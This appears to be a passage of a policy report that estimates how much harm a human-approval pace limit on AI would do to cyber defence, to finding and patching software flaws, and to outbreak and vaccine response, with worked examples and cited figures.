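Reviewers can also get through a queue by reading less. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, review under pressure turns into rubber-stamping, which still causes delay but no longer provides protection. The article's example is a Microsoft programme in which American "digital escorts" entered code changes for engineers in China, often without understanding the changes. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each request could clear 720 an hour and eliminate the queue, but the review would lose most of its purpose.

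### What delay does to layered defences

A long wait doesn't always mean a successful attack, because most networks have several layers of defence. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models this case. An attacker must get through every layer before the defenders find and remove them. The chance that a single attack succeeds is

e^(−λτn)

where λ is the rate at which defenders detect and remove intruders, τ is the time an attacker needs to pass one layer, and n is the number of layers. If N attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N. On average it takes e^(λτn) attacks to produce one success.

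If a network has ten layers that each delay an attacker by 30 minutes, and its defenders need an average of 30 minutes to find and remove an intruder, then λτ equals 1, the value Lohn uses in several of his examples. At that value, about one attack in 22,000 (e^10) succeeds.

Lohn's formula has no separate term for approval time, and the result depends heavily on how one adds it. If every step of the investigation and response needs approval, the delay lowers λ, which weakens all ten layers. A 30-minute delay doubles the average removal time to an hour and halves λτ, so the attacker needs only e^5, or about 148, attacks. If the rule requires just one approval per intrusion and it always takes the same time, the attacker gets a head start of one layer for a 30-minute delay and four layers for a two-hour delay. The last column of the table assumes one approval per intrusion, with a waiting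 time that varies as it does in the queue above.

| Average approval time | Approval slows every step | One approval, fixed wait | One approval, variable wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,000 attacks per success | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 5 minutes | 5,300 | 18,600 | 18,400 |
| 30 minutes | 148 | 8,100 | 2,000 |
| 2 hours | 7 | 400 | 9 |

A single quick approval does little harm. An average wait of two hours is ruinous if the wait varies, because some attackers will strike when the queue is longest. Anyone drafting a cap should therefore require one approval per intrusion instead of one per action, and should set a maximum wait as well as an average.

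Lohn draws a hopeful conclusion from the model. Because the number of layers is in the exponent, a few more can offset an enormous increase in attacks. With λτ at 1, about 21 layers keep the chance of any breach to one in 1,000 against a million attacks, and about 35 do so against a trillion. But λτ is in the exponent too. If waiting for approval halves λτ, the defender needs about 42 layers against a million attacks. Attackers who double their speed have the same effect on each attack's chances, and they can also make more attempts. If both sides speed up equally, each attack's chances stay the same, but they rise if attackers speed up and a cap keeps the defender from matching them.

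Delay can also help the defence. Lohn notes that defenders can slow an intruder by locking accounts, throttling data transfers, or requiring human approval before risky actions. These measures increase τ. If they added 30 minutes to each of the ten layers without slowing the defenders' response, the number of attacks per success would rise from 22,000 to about 485 million. A cap that slowed both sides equally would return that number to 22,000. Requiring approval therefore helps when it applies to actions an intruder would want to take, such as exporting a customer database or creating an administrator account, but does harm when it delays the actions that remove the intruder. A uniform cap delays both kinds of action, and it slows an outside attacker only where the attacker has to go through the organisation's approval system.

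Lohn also models attackers who learn from failed attempts. In one example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences that take an average of 20 attempts to break, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. The chance that any of them gets through undetected is below 5%. If a backlog meant staff acted on only half of the detections, the same formula would give about 70 successful attackers.

These figures are all illustrative. The model treats layers as equal and independent, but one stolen administrator password can open several at once. Lohn calls his equations simplifications meant to build intuition. They are better evidence of which delays matter most than of how many attacks a real hospital can survive.

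### The dispute over "machine speed"

Hutchins rejects the premise that AI has suddenly made attacks too fast for people. Writing in September 2026, he points out that the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds in 2003, and that WannaCry spread by itself without AI. Language models are slower than ordinary code. Breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and he saw little sign that criminals were adopting AI, since they could buy cheaper tools that worked better. He also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took over a simulated company network in only three of ten attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and nobody was defending it.

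Part of this case is now out of date. The British and American reports from November show that significant numbers of attackers now use AI agents. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC called for a new assessment of cyber risk after two AI models solved the Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw.

His main recommendation, that organisations make their networks harder to break into instead of buying AI to chase intruders, has held up better. They can store passwords where an attacker who controls the computer cannot reach them, give each machine a different administrator password, and stop office computers from connecting to one another unless they need to. The NCSC also says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

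Hardening makes a human-pace cap less harmful, because a barrier can stop an attack without anyone having to approve a response. In Lohn's second model, each defence either stops an attack or fails with probability p, and an attack succeeds only if all n defences fail. The average number of attacks needed for one success is 1/p^n, which does not depend on response time. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, that is about 4,600 attacks, and each further defence of the same quality multiplies the number by 2.3.

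A cap would therefore harm a well-hardened bank much less than a hospital that relies on catching intruders after they get in. The hospital could harden its network too, but Hutchins concedes that executives often see this work as slow, expensive and disruptive. Until it is finished, a slow response remains dangerous. His argument doesn't support a cap on response speed either, because he wants some alerts to trigger isolation immediately, with no person involved.

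### Which responses need advanced AI

The fastest response often needs no advanced AI. An alert that someone is copying passwords from a computer's memory is rarely false, and Hutchins writes that nearly all commercial detection software can respond by immediately disconnecting the machine and locking the account. The software does this by following a fixed rule, so a limit written for AI agents would not affect it, but a limit on all "automated decisions" would disable one of the best defences against fast attacks. The FBI advises organisations to automatically isolate affected systems and cancel stolen credentials, then have staff review the action.

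Many organisations hold back from automatic isolation because it can also stop legitimate work. One security executive told CRN that security staff worry about losing their jobs if their response cuts off the chief executive's email. Martin reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon makes the same point about AI agents. He thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, because a bad firewall rule or a botched update can cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

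A rough calculation shows how both views can be right. Suppose an intruder on a laptop would do 1,000 times as much damage during the approval wait as a mistaken isolation would. Immediate isolation is then worthwhile if the alert has more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. For a hospital's records server, a mistaken shutdown might do half as much damage as an intruder would during the wait, which raises the threshold to about 33%. Chismon's agency suggests judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An employee can reconnect a laptop in minutes, but restoring the records server wouldn't undo the harm to a patient whose drug allergy was missed during the shutdown.

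Advanced AI is more useful where no fixed rule applies. It can sort ambiguous alerts, trace an intruder across several machines, and work out which passwords the intruder has probably stolen. Most of this is reading and analysis, which a well-drafted cap would not slow. Hutchins estimates that a leading model would still need 20 seconds to four and a half minutes to process evidence the length of his article, and he considers many such tools unreliable.

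The hardest cases are drastic actions based on an AI system's own judgement, such as shutting down a company's remote access because the system infers that an intruder is using it. That decision cannot be reduced to a fixed rule, and a wrong decision could stop the whole business. Chismon says defenders cannot yet rely on AI agents for this, although his agency is building a programme called Cyber Shield that would use them to find and fix weaknesses across government networks. For now, requiring human approval causes delay but also prevents some serious mistakes. The case for automation will grow stronger if the agents become more reliable or attackers get faster.

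Organisations can also make the human decision before an attack. CISA advises them to name staff who may carry out containment steps that others have already approved and tested. A human-pace cap could allow such advance approval for AI agents too. A manager might decide that an agent may isolate any office laptop showing signs of password theft, but may not touch the payment system. The agent could then isolate 60 laptops in an hour without adding to the queue, leaving the reviewer time for decisions nobody had foreseen.

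## Estimating the cost of delay in finding and repairing software flaws

Intruders often get in through a software flaw that someone could have repaired. An hour's delay can be decisive during a live intrusion, but repairing a flaw usually takes weeks or months, so an extra hour may make no difference. The harm a pace limit does here depends on which part of the repair it slows.

### From discovery to installed repair

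A repair has five stages. Someone discovers the flaw. The finder checks that it is real and discloses it, usually privately, to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. They test the patch and publish it. Finally, everyone who uses the software has to install it, often after testing it on their own systems.

Attackers may find a flaw before any defender does, or while the maintainers are still working on the patch. Once the patch is public, they can compare the old code with the new, see where the flaw was, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

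The exposure window is the period in which attackers can use a flaw against a particular system. It opens when the first attacker works out how to exploit the flaw and closes when the system's owner installs the patch.

People who find a software flaw customarily keep its details private for a time to protect users. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they wait 90 days after discovery or, if maintainers finish a patch sooner, about 45 days after the patch comes out.

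The slowest stage largely determines how long a repair takes. The total delay for a single flaw is the sum of the delays at each stage, so saving a day on discovery makes little difference if installation takes two months. When flaws arrive steadily, the stage with the least capacity also limits how many get repaired. If maintainers can write only ten patches a week, finding 100 flaws a week instead of 50 lengthens the queue without increasing the number of patches.

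### What AI has done at the early stages

The best-documented test of AI at this work is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past flaws, in real open-source software (whose code anyone can read). A system could earn up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch, with fewer for late answers. The organisers tested each patch against every team's triggering inputs.

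The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each completed task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. All 11 were in Java programs, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The systems patched none of the six unplanted flaws in C, an older language that much basic internet software uses.

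Zhang and colleagues found that most teams' patches were right more than 75% of the time, but two teams' patches were right only 32% and 23% of the time, mainly because their systems submitted bursts of bad answers on a few tasks. The contest had referees to reject these answers, but in an ordinary software project a maintainer has to do it.

The leading laboratories have since applied similar methods to software in daily use. Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, or about three a week (The Hacker News, 2025). The company had human researchers review every patch before submitting it (Google DeepMind, 2025), which in effect limited the agent to a human pace. OpenAI's Codex Security examined more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings (The Hacker News, 2026).

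Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 partner organisations in April 2026. Within about a month, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

*Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in November and more than 1,400 in October. A year earlier, it averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with much of the increase.

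### Where repairs pile up

AI has sped up discovery far more than the later stages. The figures below come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 went directly, without the firms' review |
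| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 94% of the findings that the firms reviewed were real, so false alarms explain little of the drop. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" in disclosure. Patching is the next obstacle, since maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. However, the dashboard probably undercounts patches, and maintainers have had little time to fix the most recently reported flaws.

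Many maintainers are volunteers. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to limit the pace of its flaw reports because they needed more time to design patches. Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Customers used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

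In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the early figures. He complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release details, and he denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended and digital fingerprints of thousands of others. Outsiders can later check these fingerprints against the full reports. This answers part of Schneier's complaint about secrecy, but the low number of patches remains a problem even if every finding is real.

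Installing fixes adds more delay. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* reports that critical flaws in web applications take a median of 35 days to fix and flaws of all kinds take an average of 252 days, while attackers take about five days on average to start exploiting a flaw. These figures are second-hand, and they predate this autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks, so attackers may now be faster.

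Official deadlines are also measured in weeks. Attackers were already using one of the flaws Microsoft patched on 10 November, and could exploit it through Outlook, Microsoft's email program. CISA gave federal agencies until the end of the month to install the patch (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*). A one-day approval step would use a twentieth of that time.

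The longest delays are in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that these systems can go without patches for years or even decades. Some cannot be shut down long enough to install a patch. Others use software whose developer has gone out of business, or need an old version to work with other equipment. A faster AI model does not help a water plant that has no way to install a patch. Google's Chrome browser, by contrast, gets frequent updates and is little affected by such delays. Geller (2026), in *'What the hell is going on?'*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws in them.

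### A worked example

Suppose a more capable AI model comes out on day 0. Defenders use it to find a flaw in ten days and take another seven to check and disclose it. The maintainers need 14 days to write a patch, which is Anthropic's average for serious flaws, and four to test and publish it. The patch therefore comes out on day 35. A hospital that uses the software takes 35 more days to install it and is safe on day 70.

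If attackers learn of the flaw only from the patch and need five days to exploit it, they can attack from day 40. The hospital's exposure window is then 30 days. But attackers may find the flaw themselves, possibly sooner. The table shows the window, in days, for three assumptions about the attackers and for a 30-day delay in different places.

| What the limit slows | Attackers learn only from the patch | Attackers would find the flaw on day 60 | Attackers would find the flaw on day 20 |
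|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Defenders' discovery, by 30 days | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| Discovery by both sides, by 30 days | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Installation, by 30 days | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Slower installation always lengthens the window by the full 30 days, though a hospital already under attack from day 20 starts from a longer window. Slower discovery by defenders adds the full 30 days if attackers already know about the flaw, but adds nothing if they depend on the patch to find it, because the patch comes out later too. If the limit delays both sides equally, the window stays the same.

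Short approval steps matter little in this example. If a human-pace cap added one day to each of the five stages, the hospital would install the patch on day 75 instead of day 70. If attackers learned of the flaw from the patch, the hospital's window of exposure would grow by only one day, because four of the five approvals would come before the patch was published.

The same cap would hurt a cloud company that writes its own software and installs patches automatically on its own servers. If its AI tools take two days to find a flaw and install the patch, five one-day approvals would extend this to seven days. If attackers already knew of the flaw, the company would be exposed for three and a half times as long. A cap therefore does the most harm where the whole process is already automated, and it will harm more organisations, and harm them more, as they automate testing and installation.

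Slowing discovery would also do less harm while reviewers have such a large backlog. If Anthropic's models had found half as many candidates, the total would still have been about 19,000, roughly twice the combined number that the firms reviewed and that Anthropic reported directly. The slowdown would still have done some harm, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious flaws and would have had fewer to choose from.

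One missed flaw can matter a great deal if attackers already know about it. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in SQLite, a widely used database program. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that developers patched it before anyone exploited it. Finding it a month later might have left every user exposed for that month. Nobody can tell in advance which of 38,000 candidates is such a case, so an average understates the value of fast discovery.

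Faster programming also creates more code to check. OpenAI says that AI agents are speeding up software development and making security review a bottleneck. A limit that slowed AI security reviews but not AI programming would let new flaws build up faster.

### The cost of haste

Organisations delay installation partly to test patches, and skipping the tests can be expensive. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The update was meant to help CrowdStrike's software recognise new attack techniques, and the company sent it to all customers at once to protect them quickly. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand.

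Something similar happened at the US National Security Agency (NSA) in November 2026, when its internal network for sharing classified information went down. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the director of national intelligence and other sources traced the outage to patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Officials did not suspect a cyberattack and said that mission-critical systems kept working, according to Outlook India's *'When You're Big And Powerful, Things Happen'* (2026).

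The link between hasty patching and that month's other outages is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks blamed outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration said that AI had nothing to do with their own outages, according to *The NSA's Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* (Tangermann, 2026). Former security officials still warned more generally, in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime if staff are not careful.

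Attackers can tolerate more mistakes than defenders can. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists defenders' need for reliability among the attackers' advantages. An attack that fails nine times in ten can still be worth trying, but nobody would install a patch that crashed one computer in ten.

An example with invented figures shows how long it is worth testing a patch. Suppose a bank faces a 0.1% chance per day of a $10 million break-in until it installs a patch, so each day of waiting costs $10,000 on average. Installing the patch untested carries a 1% chance of a $5 million outage, an average cost of $50,000. If one day of testing cuts the chance of an outage to 0.2%, the bank saves $40,000 on average, more than the $10,000 cost of waiting. If a second day cuts it only to 0.1%, the bank saves just $5,000 more, so it should install the patch after one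 day. If attackers are already using the flaw and the daily chance of a break-in is 2%, waiting costs $200,000 a day and the bank should install the patch immediately.

Few patches are that urgent. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws in the year to late November, 4.7 times the number for 2025, but only 21 that Microsoft had marked as exploited, compared with 23 the year before. KBY is a small technology site, and the count covers only attacks that someone noticed. Even so, it suggests that organisations can test most patches for a few days and rush only a handful. Severity scores are a poor way to choose those few. The exploited Outlook flaw scored only 6.5 out of 10, while Microsoft rated 63 other flaws in the same release as critical.

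### Staged release

Many software companies limit their own pace by releasing an update in stages. They send it to a small share of computers, watch for faults, and then send it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of its customers' computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since started releasing such updates in stages.

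Releasing a patch in stages delays it for most computers. Suppose a company updates 1% of computers immediately, another 9% after one day and the remaining 90% after two days. The average delay is about 1.9 days. If attackers need five days to turn the patch into an attack, every computer will be updated before the attack begins. If attackers are already using the flaw, computers stay exposed for an average of 1.9 days during the rollout, so the company might shorten the stages to a few hours.

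A human-pace cap could allow staged release, which gives people time to notice a mistake, instead of requiring them to approve every change beforehand. For instance, an AI agent might install a patch on 1% of a company's computers by itself and need a person's permission only before installing it on more. This would keep most of the cap's protection against a damaging error, because an error in the first stage could not reach the other 99%.

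Staging works less well for an organisation with one critical system. A hospital with a single records server cannot install a patch on 1% of its servers first. It can test the patch on a copy of the server, but many small organisations have neither a copy nor the staff to maintain one.

### Why slower discovery can help as well as harm

Attackers can use the same search as defenders to find flaws. When Anthropic (2026) announced its programme with partner organisations in April, it said that AI models could surpass all but the most skilled people at both finding and exploiting flaws. The two tasks are closely related because, to prove that a flaw was real, the contest systems had to produce an input that triggered it, which is also the first step in building an attack.

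Even a successful repair can create danger. If defenders find and patch a flaw that attackers would never have found by themselves, the hospital in the example spends 30 days exposed to anyone who has studied the patch. It would never have been exposed if the flaw had stayed undiscovered. Microsoft alone releases more than 1,000 patches a month that attackers can study, and AI can help them do it. Anthropic acknowledges that the period in which people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly "presents new risks", although it expects software to become much safer in the long run.

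Faster discovery of flaws benefits organisations that install patches quickly, but may at first hurt those that install them slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly expect AI-based defence in general to help well-resourced defenders while others fall further behind. Lohn reviewed nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field.

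A limit on AI development could help organisations that are slow to patch if it also held attackers back. It would delay the next jump in flaw discovery, and maintainers could use the time to work through the roughly 4,500 unpatched flaws that Anthropic has reported. A cap on using existing models to find flaws would be worse, because criminals would ignore it.

The cost of delay depends heavily on how capable the models outside the limit are. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026 that anyone can download. In 41 attempts to exploit recent flaws in a browser component, it was never able to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result. The strongest closed models, which users can reach only through their developers, did so in an average of 20 out of 41 attempts. This was a single benchmark, and the testers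 had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do. If the gap is real, a limit on the closed models would hold back many attackers as well as defenders. But downloadable models are catching up, and attackers become more likely to find a flaw first with each month that these models improve while the limit keeps defenders' tools from improving.

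## Estimating the cost of delay in responding to outbreaks and biological attacks

A company can copy a finished software patch to a million computers in a day. A vaccine takes much longer, because researchers have to test it on people, factories have to make it, and nurses have to inject people one at a time. AI has sped up some of the earlier steps. As with software repairs, how much harm a pace limit causes depends on which step it slows.

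Responding to a deliberate attack takes the same steps as responding to a natural outbreak, but it may be harder because an attacker can choose a disease that has no vaccine.

### From the first cases to vaccination

An epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks, shows how long each step takes today. The epidemic is in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it an international emergency in May 2026. By 30 November, the country had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines.

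The response starts with detection. Health agencies scan news, rumours and clinic reports for signs of an outbreak, increasingly with AI. This work has cut detection time from seven days to two, according to a WHO Africa official quoted in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), though the figure doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of better reporting. Software cannot find cases that nobody has tested. Scientists had known Bundibugyo virus for nearly two decades and had tests for it, but *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Nuzzo, 2026) finds that gaps in the diagnostic system delayed recognition of the outbreak.

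Next, a laboratory sequences the pathogen (reads its genome), which usually takes a day or two once a sample arrives. Getting the sample to a laboratory and deciding to publish the result can take longer, and a faster AI model helps with neither.

Researchers use the genome to design tests, drugs and vaccines. For a vaccine, they choose an antigen, the part of the pathogen that the vaccine will teach the immune system to recognise. AI has made the most progress at this stage. In 2025 a team at Stanford University reported that its Virtual Lab, a group of AI agents working under a human researcher, had designed 92 antibody fragments against Covid-19 variants, two of which bound better to recent variants in laboratory tests. In June 2026 Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* described a University of Cambridge vaccine as the first designed entirely by AI to be tested in people.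 Euronews' *Scientists design first 'universal vaccine' with the help of AI* (2026) attributes a smaller role to AI. The vaccine's developers hope the approach will protect against viruses that have not yet emerged.

Researchers then make the antigen from a promising design, check that it is stable, and test it in cells and usually in animals. AI can choose which candidates to test first, but an animal still needs weeks to develop an immune response.

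Trials in people take longer still. The University of Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine had entered its first human trial by mid-July, as Deccan Chronicle's *First Human Testing Begins for Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine* (2026) reports. It was not added to a trial of whether it prevents disease until 30 November, about 139 days later. In between, researchers gathered early safety data, a WHO advisory group reviewed the evidence, and the DRC's regulator gave its approval. The second trial had begun on 26 October with an existing vaccine against a related virus, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). AI may speed up the paperwork, and PATH's *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* describes how CEPI and the health organisation PATH have assessed its use for drafting trial protocols. But AI cannot make participants develop immunity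 sooner, or show that a vaccine works before enough people in the trial have been exposed to the virus.

Manufacture can overlap with trials if someone will pay for doses that may prove useless. CEPI reports that the Serum Institute of India had already made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine when efficacy testing began, so those doses are being held until there is evidence that the vaccine works. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* (Kim, Sabet-Azad and colleagues, 2025), a paper by CEPI staff, estimates that even a well-prepared factory needs about six weeks to make and release a large batch for trials, and perhaps another eight to show that its process is reliable.

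In the last stage, distribution, AI can help by forecasting where a disease will spread. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) announces $3.9 million for projects that combine case reports, genomes and data on people's movements to guide the response in the DRC. Even with forecasts, health workers need refrigerators, roads and public trust to deliver vaccines.

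### What a day of delay costs

Early in an outbreak, each infected person infects several others and the numbers grow exponentially. If infections double every T days, a delay of d days in stopping the spread multiplies them by

2^(d/T)

If infections double every five days, a 30-day delay allows six doublings, so infections rise 64-fold. The table compares this with slower outbreaks. The last column uses the recent growth in the DRC's confirmed total, which rose from about 7,200 on 13 September to 12,100 on 30 November.

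| Delay | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 20 days | Doubling every 104 days (DRC, autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.6% more infections | 0.1% more | Less than 0.1% more |
| 1 day | 15% more | 4% more | 0.7% more |
| 5 days | Twice as many | 19% more | 3% more |
| 30 days | 64 times as many | 2.8 times as many | 1.2 times as many |

Exponential growth in cases never lasts, partly because people who recover are often immune, which leaves fewer people to infect. People also avoid crowds, wear masks or isolate the sick, and governments impose restrictions. If the DRC's cases had doubled every five days from 13 September, the total would have passed 350 million by the end of November, about three times the country's population.

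The country instead confirmed about 63 new cases and 32 deaths a day. At that steady rate, a 30-day delay to a measure that would have stopped the spread would lead to about 1,900 more cases and 950 more deaths. That is a serious loss, but far smaller than a 64-fold increase. A delay of an hour or a day matters most at the very beginning, when few people know about the outbreak and health workers can still trace everyone exposed.

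Delays later in an outbreak can also increase deaths. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* simulated Covid-19 in Rio de Janeiro, where more than 28,000 people had died before vaccination began. It estimates that starting ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25% faster would have prevented about 15,000 deaths. With a 30-day head start, the figure was about 31,700, or 45% of the deaths that followed the start of vaccination. Part of this reduction comes from the faster pace rather than the earlier start.

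### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 CEPI proposed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated what meeting that target would have achieved in the last pandemic. They fitted a transmission model to excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) in about 180 countries and territories, excluding China. In their scenario, vaccination started on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's genome became public. Each country began vaccinating 232 days earlier than it actually did, but at its historical pace.

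The table shows the deaths this would have prevented by the end of 2021. In the second row, there are also enough factories to avoid shortages, and health systems are strong enough to bring every country to at least 40% coverage in the first year.

| Scenario | Countries keep their historical restrictions | Countries lift restrictions after meeting vaccination targets |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine in 100 days | 8.33 million | 5.76 million |
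| Vaccine in 100 days, with more factories and stronger health systems | 11.01 million | 9.20 million |

The 8.33 million deaths are 57% of all excess deaths in the period. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million and high-income countries for only 1.33 million. The main reason for the difference is that rich countries had vaccinated many of their people before the deadly delta wave of 2021. Better factories and health systems add 2.7 million to the total without faster science.

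The estimate depends on how people would have behaved. Barnsley and colleagues note that governments might have kept stricter rules if they had known a vaccine was coming, or people might have taken more risks. Variants that evade immunity might also have appeared sooner. CEPI helped fund the study, but the funders had no part in its design or analysis.

A vaccine in 100 days is also the best case. Kim and colleagues think it is realistic when the safety and dosing of a vaccine against a close relative of the pathogen are already known. If researchers have an antigen but little human data, they expect at least 150 to 180 days. For an unknown pathogen the minimum is 200 to 230 days, because researchers must design the antigen first. If a Covid-19 vaccine had taken 180 days, the 8.33 million would fall to about 5.5 million by simple proportion.

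Vaccinating quickly also does less good if the vaccine is poor. *Health and economic impacts of Lassa vaccination campaigns in West Africa* models a hypothetical pandemic strain of Lassa virus. Meeting the 100-day targets would avert 74% of the lost years of healthy life if the vaccine were 70% effective against both infection and disease, but only 22% if it protected against disease but not infection. For ordinary Lassa fever, vaccinating in response to local outbreaks achieved a tenth of the benefit of vaccinating people beforehand.

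### The Covid-19 timeline under a human-pace cap

The first Covid-19 vaccine was approved 326 days after scientists sequenced the virus, according to *Pandemic preparedness and response*, a survey of experts on the 100 Days Mission. Moderna's vaccine took about two weeks longer, but its dates show clearly how long each step took. The last column of the table gives estimates of how much time a human-pace cap would have added if AI had done as much of the work as it can today and each approval had taken one day.

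| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Delay from a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 | 1 day for one design; 20 days if AI refined it in 20 rounds and each needed approval |
| Making the first trial batch | 13 January–7 February | 25 | Little or none, because staff already approve each batch |
| Testing the batch and preparing the trial | 7 February–16 March | 38 | Little or none, because regulators already approve the trial |
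| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 | Perhaps a day or two for documents drafted by AI |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 27 July–16 November | 112 | None |
| Final analysis and regulator's decision | 16 November–18 December | 32 | Little or none, because people already make the decision |

Design took two of the 342 days because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which antigen to use. An AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those two days. Trials took most of the remaining time. Manufacturers produced the vaccine at scale during the trials, but shortages still limited vaccination for much of 2021.

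A cap's share of the whole timeline is a poor measure of the harm it does, because a delay at the design stage postpones everything after it. Dividing Barnsley and colleagues' 8.33 million deaths by their 232 days gives an average of about 36,000 deaths per day of delay. At that rate, 20 extra days would lead to about 720,000 deaths, even though 20 days is a small share of 342. The average is crude, because a day's delay leads to more deaths before a large wave than after it.

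A cap on AI could do more harm when the pathogen is unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI could help select an antigen by computer, and a factory could then start making trial doses before anyone had shown that the antigen provokes immunity. This would cut the minimum time from 200–230 days to 150–180. A cap strict enough to prevent the whole saving would add about 50 days, or 1.8 million deaths at Covid-19's average daily death toll. But most of the saving comes from a decision to manufacture early, which people would make anyway. Requiring a few approvals in the design work would lose only a few of those days.

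The expected number of deaths from a limit on AI development depends on how likely a pandemic is while researchers wait for a better model. *Pandemic preparedness and response* cites a 27.5% chance of another pandemic as bad as Covid-19 within ten years, which is roughly 0.5% in any two months. Suppose a limit delays the next model by two months, and that model alone would have saved the full 50 days. The expected toll is then 0.5% of 1.8 million deaths, or about 9,000. This estimate is probably too high, since existing models can do some of the same work. It also leaves out people the delay would protect by keeping the better model from attackers.

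### Whether defence can keep up with attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have a strong advantage in biology. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can spread widely before defenders have a treatment. Treatments are slow to develop, and many viruses still have no cure. They conclude that governments must restrict access to AI systems that could help engineer biological weapons. On this view, faster AI for everyone would help attackers more than defenders.

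Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, draw a similar conclusion about "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in defensive technology to offset the spread of powerful AI. They attribute the idea to a 2023 essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. They are pessimistic about it because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

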